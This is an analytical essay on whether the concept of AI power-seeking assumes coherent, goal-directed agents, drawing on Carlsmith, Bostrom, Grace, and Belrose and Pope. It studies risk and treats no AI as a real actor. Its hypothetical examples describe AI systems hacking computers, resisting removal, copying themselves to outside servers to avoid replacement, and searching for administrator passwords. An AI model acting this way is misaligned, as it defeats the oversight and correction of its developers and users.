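# Does defining AI power-seeking presuppose coherent, goal-directed agents?

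## What the standard definition of AI power-seeking says

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), "power-seeking" means that an AI system tries to gain or keep things such as money, computing resources, access or influence, which would help it with almost anything it might go on to do. According to one well-known argument, developers will build systems that pursue goals, and some of those goals will differ from what the developers wanted. Because power helps with nearly any goal, some of these systems will try to gain it at people's expense, and they may succeed if they are capable enough. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk.

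Critics object that the word already takes something for granted, namely an agent whose goals are stable and unified enough for talk of "seeking" to make sense. Whether they are right depends on the wording of the definition, which comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith wrote this report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. It breaks the worry into six premises about the years to 2070:

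1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (he suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth).
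5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and at more than 10 per cent a year later. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are about power-seeking, so what they claim depends on how that term is defined.

### Carlsmith's terms

Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives" in their environment. He suggests in passing that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking."

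The systems Carlsmith has in mind have three properties. The first is advanced capabilities, which means that they beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The second is what he calls agentic planning, which means that a system "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives," and does so "on the basis of models of the world". His example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller has a picture of which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses it to pick actions whose outcomes score well by some criterion, which is the objective. Carlsmith does not require any particular algorithm, only that the system does something close enough to this to justify the same predictions. He also says he is not assuming that its objectives stay constant across circumstances.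 MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board or video game in order to plan its moves, qualifies, but a thermostat or a forest fire does not. A language model that writes a business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it produces the plan as a way of choosing outputs that promote some objective of its own.

The remaining property is strategic awareness. A planner has it if its models can represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the physical world. Such a system could answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human could, and it would use the same models to plan. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the game of Go.

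Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". Suppose a designer wants a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudged a share price. The designer did not intend the loss, but the loss is not misalignment, because the system was pursuing the right objective. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and mistakes like this one to an employee giving a bad presentation.

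Misaligned power-seeking means "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, "arising from problems with that system's objectives".

Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned ("PS" for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input. A system is practically PS-aligned if it does not do so "on any of the inputs it will in fact receive". Inputs are information that reaches the system through the channels its designers meant it to use, so rewriting its internal parameters does not count as an input. Practical PS-alignment depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. Designers can try to achieve it by shaping what the system pursues, restricting what it encounters, or both.

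### The electrical grid

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain kinds of storm. People in town B may suffer badly. The system is misaligned, but the example so far doesn't involve power in the political or strategic sense, and Carlsmith doesn't see it as a threat to humanity's future.

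But the system is trying to gain power if it hacks into additional computers to work out better ways of getting electricity to town A, and it is trying to keep the power it has if it resists when engineers try to take it off the grid. The table also includes two other versions, a sensor fault and an authorised purchase, which are not in Carlsmith's report but follow from his definitions.

| What the grid system does | Misaligned? | Seeking power? |
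|---|---|---|
| Cuts off town B because a faulty sensor reports a broken line | No | No |
| Cuts off town B because its objectives favour town A in storms | Yes | No |
| Hacks into more computers to serve town A better | Yes | Yes, to gain it |
| Resists removal so that it can go on serving town A | Yes | Yes, to keep it |
| Buys more computing time, as its designers asked, to serve both towns | No | Yes, but as intended |

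An observer in town B could not tell the sensor fault from the flawed objective, because the lights go out in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a claim about what the system was aiming at.

### Where goals enter the definition

Goals come in at three points, and an objection to one of them need not touch the others.

The planning condition limits which systems the argument covers. It explicitly mentions objectives, but it is a condition on the six premises, not part of the definition of misaligned power-seeking. A critic who doubts that future systems will plan therefore doubts that the argument applies to any of them, which is a different objection from saying that the term "power-seeking" presupposes goal-directed agents.

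The definition itself includes the words "active efforts". Carlsmith explains them by contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He says pathogens and computer viruses come closer, but they also lack the relevant kind of agency. His July 2024 post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, is more exact. In that framework, a system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. He extends the framework to milder cases, such as interfering with shutdown. Effort in this sense requires a prediction and a choice that depends on it, which is a fairly thin notion of having a goal but still more than a tendency to end up with more power.

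The clause "arising from problems with that system's objectives" also requires that the system have objectives, that something be wrong with them, and that this fault explain the behaviour. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of how to attribute behaviour to such a fault, and he doubts that the line between bad objectives and other faults "will always be deep or easily drawn". If necessary, he says, one could stop talking about alignment and speak only of unintended behaviour.

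Carlsmith later moved some way in that direction. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (February 2025) says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it engages in certain listed kinds of power-seeking behaviour that neither its user nor its designer intended. This definition omits the 2021 clause about faulty objectives. But the listed behaviours include "trying to escape from an operating environment" and harming humans "as a means of gaining/maintaining power", which still involve effort towards an end. The 2021 definition refers to goals in two places, and the clause about objectives looks easier to do without.

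### Instrumental convergence

None of this gives a reason to expect power-seeking. The usual reason is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which is older than Carlsmith's report. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) presents it as a way to predict what an intelligent system would do without knowing its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Having certain things raises an agent's chance of achieving its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His simplest example is survival. An agent with a goal in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence.

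Bostrom built on Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that neither of them explicitly used the word "power" much. Later writers counted power itself among the convergent goals. Carlsmith treats the items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation, better cognition and more resources, as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its objectives.

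Carlsmith's version is narrower, covering only systems that have all three of his properties and are less than fully aligned. If some of such a system's misaligned behaviour involves strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives, then "in general and by default" one should expect misaligned power-seeking from it on some inputs too. Carlsmith thus infers one kind of misaligned behaviour from another, whereas Bostrom infers the pursuit of the usual means from having a goal.

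Carlsmith adds that this is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". This is consistent with his remark a page earlier that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", because a system might not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Given what he means by power, its usefulness is close to a matter of definition. The claim that a planner will notice this usefulness and act on it is about how real systems work, and it could be false. His grid system, for example, might make sophisticated plans to send electricity only to town A but never consider plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because training had discouraged that kind of thinking. He thinks this is possible, but calls it "a delicate dance" for a system that understands what power would do for it.

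Carlsmith's empirical example is modest. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned strategies that depended on gaining control of the blocks and ramps. This shows that training can produce resource-grabbing that nobody directly rewarded. The example is much weaker evidence about planning, since Carlsmith finds it unclear how much planning to ascribe to the players. It is also limited because the trainers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

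Bales and colleagues note that instrumental convergence relies on the assumption that AI systems have goals of some kind, which they suggest may deserve more scrutiny than it has had. Much of the scrutiny so far concerns whether AI systems are "coherent".

### Four meanings of "coherent"

The word has at least four meanings in this debate, and evidence for or against one of them often says little about the rest.

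Preference coherence is the decision-theory sense of "coherence". A system has it if an observer can describe its choices as maximising expected utility. This means that there is a single function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome *o*, such that the system always picks an action *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*), the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is given *a*. A system that strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X is not coherent in this sense, because no function can satisfy *u*(X) > *u*(Y) > *u*(Z) > *u*(X).

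Error consistency is a statistical measure of how similar a model's errors are across repeated attempts at the same task. A calculator with a wiring fault may make perfectly consistent errors, but nobody would say it has a goal.

Within-task persistence means keeping to one assigned task over many steps. Carlsmith calls something close to this "adequate execution coherence", which requires the system's later actions to fit together well enough to carry out the plan it chose. People often fail to do this, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then does not.

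Unity across contexts means having the same goals in different conversations, roles and deployments. The person who skips the gym may want the same things at home, at work and on holiday, and so have a lot of unity but little persistence. A game-playing program has a lot of persistence but little unity, because it works towards victory until the last move but has no goals outside the game.

### Applying the word and predicting the behaviour

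Carlsmith's definition applies to individual occasions. The system must actively try to gain or keep power, its designers must not have intended this, and a fault in its objectives must explain it. Suppose the grid system learns that engineers will replace it, begins to copy itself to an outside server, and then abandons the attempt when a routine request arrives. The system did not persist, but it still tried to preserve itself, so Carlsmith's term fits if the attempt came from its flawed objectives.

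Predicting power-seeking requires different support from identifying it after it happens. Carlsmith argues that we should expect a system to seek power by default in a given circumstance if it would be planning towards problematic objectives, seeking power would promote those objectives, and the system's models put it in a position to recognise this. This inference does not require the system to have the same objectives in every circumstance. Consistency across circumstances still matters as evidence, because a forecaster who has observed the system only in ordinary conditions needs some reason to think it would pursue the same objectives in extreme ones.

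Carlsmith acknowledges that this step may be weak. He says he has tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions of planning and strategic awareness, and he warns that looser versions of those concepts may not support them. He describes the risk of using a weak concept at one point in the argument and a strong one at another. This would be easy to do, for example by calling a system a planner because it planned once and then predicting its behavior as though it always planned.

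In a second essay from February 2025, Carlsmith gives a longer list of conditions for the central cases of power-seeking. A planning process must drive the system's behaviour in the case at hand, and the ability to plan is not enough. The system must carry its plan through, and the plans it considers must include some that involve going rogue. Its motivations must concern outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for power to be worth acquiring. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to steal computing resources and use them. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions, whereas in 2021 he thought the systems of that time either did not plan in his sense or lacked strategic awareness.

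Even then the attempt must be worth making by the system's own standards. Carlsmith sets out the considerations in a diagram, which amounts roughly to an inequality. Let *p* be the chance of success as the system sees it, *A* the value it places on the power it would win, *I* its aversion to what it would have to do on the way, *F* its aversion to failure, and *S* the value of its best alternative, all on one scale. The attempt is rational when

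*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who has even odds of successfully hacking her company's payment system for about $10 million and then living on the run. At *p* = ½ the condition becomes *A* − *I* − *F* > 2*S*, so the value of the money to her (*A*), minus her scruples (*I*) and her dread of failure (*F*), must be more than twice the value of carrying on with her job (*S*). Carlsmith says that appeals to instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier ones, were too vague about this balance of incentives. An argument can show that a system has some incentive to seek power without showing that its incentives favour doing so overall.

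One can also predict power-seeking without most of this vocabulary. In a footnote to the 2021 report, Carlsmith sketches an argument that never mentions objectives. If a system reliably brings about a certain type of outcome in many complex circumstances, if there is reason to expect that behaviour to generalise to a new circumstance, and if seeking power there would promote the same type of outcome, then one should expect the system to seek power there. This argument depends almost entirely on the claim about generalisation, and Carlsmith concedes that it is weaker if developers trained the system to produce those outcomes without visible power-seeking. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on the expectation that something like planning towards objectives will develop inside the system.

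## The charge that the definition assumes coherent goals

Carlsmith's footnote shows that one can predict power-seeking without using the word "objective", but he keeps the word in his main argument, as do most other writers. Critics object to what the word implies. Someone who hears that an AI system "seeks power" may picture an ambitious politician, whose goals are the same in private as in public and from one year to the next. Many AI systems do not obviously have such stable goals. A chatbot may argue a landlord's case in one conversation and his tenant's in the next, equally well and without favouring either. Such a system is context-bound, meaning that its apparent goals depend on the prompt, role or situation and do not carry over to others.

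The charge has four steps:

1. Seeking implies a goal. A system seeks power only if it acts as it does because power would serve some goal, or because power is the goal.
2. A goal that explains behaviour across situations must be stable and unified. It has to stay the same from one situation to the next, and it has to govern the whole system and not just one part or role.
3. Some AI systems have no such goal, or at least nobody has shown that they have one.
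4. So either "power-seeking" does not apply to these systems, or anyone who applies it credits them with something unproven.

If the term "power-seeking" does not apply to systems that may lack coherent goals, Carlsmith's premises about power-seeking exclude those systems, however much damage they might do. But a speaker who applies the term only by assuming that such a system has a unified goal is assuming something that should be shown with evidence.

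On a strong reading, "power-seeking" applies only to a system with stable, unified goals across situations. On a weak reading, it applies to any system that plans towards some objective on a given occasion. The conclusion follows from the four steps only on the strong reading.

The charge has three versions, and a critic can hold any one of them without the others. The conceptual version is that the word "power-seeking" entails a goal of the demanding kind, so anyone who uses it has already assumed such a goal. The evidential version is that nobody has a reliable way to trace behaviour to a system's objectives. The argumentative version is that writers define power-seeking with a weak notion of a goal, which many systems satisfy, and then predict it with a strong one, which perhaps few satisfy.

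### What the word entails

Carlsmith accepts that seeking requires more than a tendency. He prefers the word "planning" partly because people use "trying" loosely. They will say a microwave is trying to warm their food, but they are less tempted to say it is planning to. He credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a fire, which she often uses against proposed definitions of agency. A fire fairly reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome, so it meets many of those definitions, but it is not an agent.

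This supports the first step, at least for Carlsmith's definition. He sets aside systems that value power for its own sake, but those systems would also have a goal. Some writers avoid the step by defining power-seeking without goals, in terms of selection or options gained. Later sections discuss their proposals.

However, Carlsmith requires much less than a unified goal. He does not assume that a planner plans in all circumstances, or that its objectives are simple or long-term. A system may plan only when given a task and have no objectives between tasks. He also tries not to rely on the idea that a system maximises a utility function. His text therefore supports the weak reading, and a critic who presses the conceptual version against him has to argue that the word has the strong meaning however he defines it. People may hear it that way, which would be a reason to choose another word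 but would not show that his argument contains a false assumption.

### Tracing behaviour to an objective

The evidential version has better support, some of it from Carlsmith. He admits that he has no rigorous way to attribute behaviour to faulty objectives, and this difficulty comes up in his own examples.

Carlsmith counts a trading system that misjudged a share price as mistaken but not misaligned. He grants in a footnote that one could also blame what the system was trying to do, because, given its false beliefs, the designer would have been better off if it had been trying to *lose* money. Carlsmith says that calling the system aligned relies on a common-sense interpretation of its objectives and capabilities taken together.

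The electrical grid example raises the same difficulty. If the system never tries to seize computing power, it may not consider such plans, or it may consider them and give them a low score. The first looks like a limit on its planning and the second like a fact about its objectives, but Carlsmith finds the distinction blurry. Someone who sees only that the system leaves other people's computers alone cannot tell which description is right.

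Hadshar (2023) found the same problem in experiments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which she wrote for the research group AI Impacts, covers goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it later. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar points out that the researchers could observe only the agent's behaviour, so they could not know what goal, if any, it had learned, even though reaching the corner is the natural interpretation.

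If an experimenter moves the cheese and the agent still heads for the empty corner, the agent was not aiming at cheese. But this test cannot distinguish an agent that aims at the corner from one that has only learned a habit of moving up and right. That would take another test, such as blocking the usual route and seeing whether the agent finds another way to the corner.

Hadshar's medical example is harder to classify. A system trained on photographs to diagnose skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, and it did badly on more varied photographs. One could say it has the wrong goal and is competently detecting rulers, or that it has the right goal and is bad at diagnosis. Carlsmith's definition of misalignment requires a choice between these descriptions, but the system's results on the photographs are consistent with both.

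The review also draws on interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI and none of whom was a sceptic. Hadshar acknowledges that the sample was small. The evidence on goal-directedness is thinner still, because nearly all the quotations come from one person, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind. She said it was very hard to distinguish real goal-directedness from learned heuristics (rules of thumb), and that "we don't really understand the phenomenon that well". She described "goal misgeneralisation" as something of a shorthand, since the system might just be following the wrong heuristic.

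Krakovna applied the same caution to power-seeking. Language models tend to agree with their users, and one could see this as a way of gaining influence over them, but she thought it was more likely a heuristic reinforced by training than an intentional bid for power. Another interviewee, Jacob Hilton, expected systems to keep generalising in unwanted ways as they reasoned more abstractly, but was much less confident that the usual stories about power-seeking would describe the result well.

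The interviews show that someone can doubt the concept without dismissing the danger, though they are not a survey of the field. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 15 years at around 10 per cent and named misaligned power-seeking as the threat that concerned her most.

In October 2023, Hadshar concluded that goal-directedness was not well defined, which made the evidence for it hard to review. She also found no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world, though that finding is little evidence about the systems in use now. The problem of attributing goals remains, since the question of what the system was aiming at arises with each new incident.

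Hadshar suggests one way around this charge. If a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, perhaps it is misaligned in the sense that matters, whatever is going on inside it. This seems reasonable to us as a rule for classifying past behaviour, but it is less useful for forecasting, because an agent with a goal and an agent with a habit may behave alike in every test so far and differently in the next one.

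### A weak goal in the definition, a strong one in the forecast

Carlsmith names muddled abstractions about agency and planning as one of his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead. He expects people to revise many of these concepts as they become familiar with advanced systems. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel objects more generally that most arguments for existential accidents rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimisation power or general intelligence or goals" and on toy thought experiments, and he doubts that these are strong evidence.

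Hadshar's review contains a small example of the shift Carlsmith warned about, from a weak concept to a strong one. She restates his condition of agentic planning as goal-directedness, and says that goal-directed systems "pursue goals consistently over long time periods", which Carlsmith's condition does not require. This is not a mistake, because she says openly that her claims are not identical to his premises. But a reader who tests a system against Carlsmith's wording and then makes forecasts from Hadshar's has switched to a stronger concept without new evidence.

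Grace made the most developed argument of this kind in 2022. She asked whether the kind of goal-directedness we have reason to expect is also the kind that leads to danger. One precise notion of goal-directedness is utility maximisation, the idea behind preference coherence. A maximiser has a reason to seek control over anything that affects the outcomes it values, which in principle may be nearly everything. But maximising takes more computation than any physical system can do. Every real system that pushes towards goals is therefore what Grace calls a pseudo-agent, and pseudo-agents vary widely.

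Grace illustrates the range with thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off. A better one might also control the windows. A system much further along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Near the weak end, she imagines a household robot made of a huge number of if-then rules, such as one that sends it north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot could keep a house tidy quite reliably, but nothing in it searches for ways to make houses tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to discover strange new ones.

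Grace also doubts that the market will push systems to become goal-directed enough to be dangerous. Buyers want to give a system an objective and leave it to do the work, which favours some goal-directedness, but they also want to avoid damaging side effects, which favours less. She notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. In the world she describes, an AI system might act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast sales and make strategic plans, but it would not try to manipulate everyone's brains, because its makers did not design it to follow that pattern of behaviour.

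The Walmart system is more of a problem for Carlsmith than the tidying robot, which does not plan and so falls outside his argument. The Walmart system plans, uses a model of the world, and may well understand what more power would do for the company. If Carlsmith is right, by default it should seek that power wherever doing so would promote a faulty objective. If Grace is right, it may plan competently within a familiar pattern and never consider options outside it. This is close to the possibility Carlsmith calls a "delicate dance." Carlsmith and Grace disagree about how common such limited planners will be, and neither has the evidence to settle it.

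Her argument is also less reassuring than it may seem, because she counts humans as pseudo-agents and thinks we resemble utility maximisers closely enough to be alarming. So a system could fall well short of perfect coherence and still be dangerous. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether greater capability would make systems more coherent.

### Goal realism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the notion of a goal more directly in 2024. They argued against what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct thing inside a system that explains what the system does. A goal realist might imagine a slot that holds the goal, attached to machinery that would pursue anything placed in the slot. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that training gives a system many heuristics that different contexts activate, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying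 the resulting behaviour. They count the philosopher Daniel Dennett as an ally, and a section below covers his account of goals as a predictive stance.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a planning system for a hospital. It prompts a language model for many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This system has an explicit internal objective, if anything does. Belrose and Pope think that with enough search it would be more likely to find plans that exploit quirks in the rating program, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, than devious ways to avoid lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's administrator into cancelling surgery. They use the example to argue that a system can have a component labelled "objective" without the whole system pursuing that objective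 flexibly and creatively.

This was a secondary part of their case, which was mainly against the counting argument. That argument says that training will probably produce an AI that feigns good behaviour, because many more possible goals would lead it to feign than not. Belrose later called the section on goal realism "an argument in the alternative". In her view, the counting argument already fails if one rejects the principle of treating all the possibilities as equally likely. She attacked goal realism for readers who wanted to keep some version of that principle.

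A goal reductionist can still meaningfully say that a system sought power if its behaviour had the right pattern. It is harder for her to say that the behaviour arose from a problem with the system's objectives, because on her view an objective summarises behaviour, and a summary does not cause the thing it summarises. This is a difficulty for the last clause of Carlsmith's 2021 definition, but not for his 2025 wording, which omits that clause. The 2021 report also does not depend on goal realism in the sense that Belrose and Pope attack. Carlsmith does not require an explicitly represented objective, only something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions.

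A reductionist will dispute whether anything is close enough for that. She expects a system in a new situation to extend the patterns it learned in training. Someone who believes the system has an inner goal expects it to look for whatever would serve that goal, even if nothing like it came up in training. If the grid system were offered control of a neighbouring country's computers, the two might predict different behaviour.

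### When a persona seeks power

Language models are the most natural examples for this charge. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we think of chatbots as playing a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on the AI company Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, suggests that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training, the further training that turns the model into a product, then brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, a user is interacting with something roughly like a character in a story that the model is writing.

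If so, the third step of the charge looks plausible for the underlying network, which can produce heroes and villains with conflicting goals. But post-training is supposed to settle on one character. If it does this well, users will meet the same Assistant with much the same goals in every conversation, and the deployed system may be fairly unified even though the network is not. So a persona account does not show that a system is context-bound, because that depends on how reliably the same character appears and whether a user can replace it by changing the prompt.

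Suppose the Assistant is working as an agent on a company's computers, learns that the company is going to replace it, and copies itself to an outside server. It is not obvious who is seeking power here, and *The Persona Selection Model* describes a range of views that bear on the question. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, in which an outer agent can use the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends. The outer agent would then be the one seeking power, and the changing characters might conceal a single steady goal, which could satisfy even the strong reading. At the other end, the network is like a neutral operating system running a simulation, and the Assistant lives inside that simulation. In that case, the Assistant seeks power but the network does not.

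Dumas, in *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, takes a position in between, suggesting that the network powers the Assistant but that the Assistant also has some power over the network. Dumas cites an experiment from the essay that might show the persona of Claude, Anthropic's model, steering a text towards an outcome it prefers even outside its own turn to speak, though other interpretations are possible. Another example, which is anecdotal, comes from stories written by models that have had no post-training. A character produces a magic book, declares that its contents will influence the rest of the story, and writes in it. Those words do influence the rest, because they become part of the text that the model has to continue.

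We doubt that anyone needs to settle this to apply Carlsmith's definition. Carlsmith allows that several parts may together make up a planner even if none of them is one. He imagines automating a chief executive's work with separate programs that propose plans, predict earnings, check legality and assign tasks. Together they are trying to maximise the company's long-term earnings, though no single program is. In the same way, one can say that the deployed system (the network, the character and the tools together) sought power.

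A critic might answer that the Assistant is only pretending, and that an actor who plays Macbeth is not seeking the Scottish crown. But the actor would not look for a sharper knife if the stage dagger failed to wound anybody. So one could check whether the system adjusts its behaviour to what would actually get it onto the server. If it looks for another password when the first one fails, it is planning towards that outcome, even if it does so in character. It is much more like the actor if it writes the same dramatic escape whether or not there is a server to escape to. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction when he excludes systems that generate plans without using them to promote an objective of their own.

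It remains unclear whether the fault lies with the Assistant's objectives, the training that produced the Assistant, or a prompt that called up a different character. Carlsmith's terms for alignment are easier to apply here because he defines them over inputs, which include prompts. A system that seeks power only when a prompt turns it into a villain is not fully PS-aligned, but it is practically PS-aligned if it never receives such a prompt.

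### Where the charge goes wrong

The first step seems right for Carlsmith's definition. The second is the contestable one. The third is an empirical claim, and later sections report attempts to measure how incoherent current systems are.

It is hard to deny that if a single goal explains what a system does across many situations, the system must have that goal in all of them. But the first step showed only that seeking power requires *a* goal, not that the goal has to explain anything beyond the occasion on which the system seeks power. To get from one to the other, the charge assumes the strong reading, which it was supposed to establish.

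We do not assume that people must have coherent goals to seek something. A clerk who robs the till during one weekend of gambling was trying to get money, even if he was honest before and after. Carlsmith makes the related point that whether people seek money depends on their circumstances. Most people will never devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. It would be odd to deny that they were seeking money when they crossed the street just because they do not seek it at every opportunity.

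Defenders of the charge can fairly reply that goals become too easy to attribute if they can be arbitrarily brief. For any twitch of a robot's arm, one can invent the goal of twitching in exactly that way. So there must be some minimum requirement for having a goal, and stability looks like a reasonable candidate.

The goal needs some stability, but not much. It has to affect what the system does, so that the system would have acted differently if it had expected different results. Suppose the grid system is copying itself to an outside server and discovers that the server is down. Looking for another server would be evidence of a goal, while continuing to send files to the dead address would be evidence of a reflex. This tests only whether the goal survives small changes within one situation, so the system could pass even if it would help the engineers remove it when given a different prompt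 the next morning. The next section discusses how little planning is enough.

Without the second step, the conceptual version is only the claim that a power-seeking system has some goal at the time, which is already an explicit part of Carlsmith's definition. The evidential version still holds, because it can be hard to tell a goal from a heuristic even on a single occasion. This makes it harder to be sure that a given incident was power-seeking, and much harder to say that a faulty objective caused it.

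The argumentative version of the charge also holds, and we think it is the most serious of the three. Showing that a system had a goal once is not enough to support a forecast about thousands of deployments. One could also show that the same goal recurs, or argue that very different goals all give a system a reason to seek power, which is what instrumental convergence is meant to show. If that argument works, even a system that argues for the landlord in the morning and the tenant in the afternoon could have a reason to seek power both times. But power would have to help with each goal enough to justify the effort of acquiring it, and the system would have to plan far enough ahead each time to see that it did.

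## The reply that limited, local planning is enough

A defender of Carlsmith's definition can grant that many AI systems are context-bound but deny that this matters. On this view, a system seeks power if it plans towards some objective on a given occasion, whether or not it has the same objective an hour later. The reply is right about what Carlsmith wrote, but it gives less support to his prediction. Some of the conditions he later added apply over periods of time, and a system can have a goal that power would help it achieve and still not seek power.

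### What Carlsmith does not assume

Carlsmith lists several things he does not assume about agentic planners. They need not plan in all circumstances, maximise expected utility (so he does not require preference coherence), or have objectives that are simple, long-term or constant. They also do not need an explicit objective function, meaning a formula or component that scores outcomes, and their objectives need not reduce to a set of things they value for their own sake.

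The rest of the list is just as permissive. A system can count as planning even if it cannot learn after training, cannot modify itself, or can only answer questions. Its plans may concern only how to divide its computing effort during a task, and they may end in a single action. Carlsmith adds that it need not be easy to tell whether a given system is planning. This last point only partly answers the evidential version of the charge. A system may have planned even if nobody can show that it did, but anyone who calls a particular incident power-seeking still has to show it.

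Carlsmith does require that the system do something "close enough" to planning. He thinks humans do something close enough that one can often predict them as if they consulted a model of the world and picked the actions whose outcomes score best. People sometimes dispute whether humans really do this, but Carlsmith thinks the dispute doesn't matter here. He holds AI systems to the same standard.

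Carlsmith contrasts pulling a hand away from a hot stove, which looks like a reflex, with working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then doing it, which is planning. A great deal of behaviour falls in between. He points out that all complex thinking consists of many simple steps. So finding heuristics inside a system does not rule out planning. He leaves some cases open, such as AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out flexible strategies over long games, but he could not say whether it does anything like representing their long-term consequences.

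Under this standard, a defender who says that a system is close enough to a planner to justify the same predictions already needs some reason to trust those predictions. A system might behave like a planner in a hundred familiar kinds of task and stop doing so in the next. Being close enough for the first hundred doesn't show that it is close enough for the rest. The standard makes most sense when applied to a specified range of circumstances, which fits Carlsmith's remark that a planner need not plan everywhere.

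### An assistant that seeks access in 2 per cent of its deployments

Practical PS-alignment, the property Carlsmith says we ultimately care about, fits the weak reading well. It concerns only the inputs a system will actually receive, and a system that engages in misaligned power-seeking even once on those inputs is not practically PS-aligned.

A hypothetical company rents out an AI assistant that does office work on its clients' computers. It runs 10,000 deployments a month, each with no memory of the others. In 200 of them, or 2 per cent, the assistant runs into a locked folder, works out that an administrator's password would let it finish the job, and looks for one. If the first place it tries is empty, it tries another. Its designers did not intend this, and they trace it to an objective that gives weight to finishing the task but none to permission. In the other 9,800 deployments, the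 assistant makes no attempt to gain extra access, even when a password is in plain view.

On the strong reading this assistant does not seek power, because it has no aim of gaining access that carries over from one deployment to the next, while on the weak reading it sought power 200 times. The weak reading gives the more sensible answer, because when the assistant broke into a client's administrator account, it was trying to gain access there, whatever it did on other people's machines. Calling this power-seeking does not imply that it threatened humanity. Carlsmith says that much misaligned power-seeking would not be especially harmful, and he credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the example of a robot policeman that pins down the wrong person but otherwise still takes instructions.

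Suppose the company's engineers now discover that all 200 episodes began with the same error message, and they send every task that might produce it to a human. This restricts what the assistant encounters without changing the model or its objectives. The assistant becomes practically PS-aligned, but not fully PS-aligned, because the message would still trigger the same behavior. Carlsmith notes that designers need to rely less on such restrictions when a system's objectives are harmless on more inputs.

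Even if the engineers can't find the trigger, they can still make a forecast. If each deployment independently has a 2 per cent chance of an episode, the chance of at least one in *n* deployments is 1 − 0.98^*n*, or about 51 per cent for 35 deployments, 87 per cent for 100, and 99 per cent for 230. This calculation assumes that next month's deployments will resemble this month's, but it requires no theory of goals, so even a very fragmented system can be predictable in this way. But the arguments about catastrophe concern power-seeking in new situations and on a larger scale, and a count of past episodes is not enough to predict that.

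### Predicting power-seeking in a new situation

For new situations Carlsmith relies on the inference described earlier, that one should expect a system to seek power by default in a circumstance C if

- (a) the system would be planning towards problematic objectives in C,
- (b) seeking power in C would promote those objectives, and
- (c) the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this.

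Since the same C appears in all three clauses, this conditional is consistent with the weak reading.

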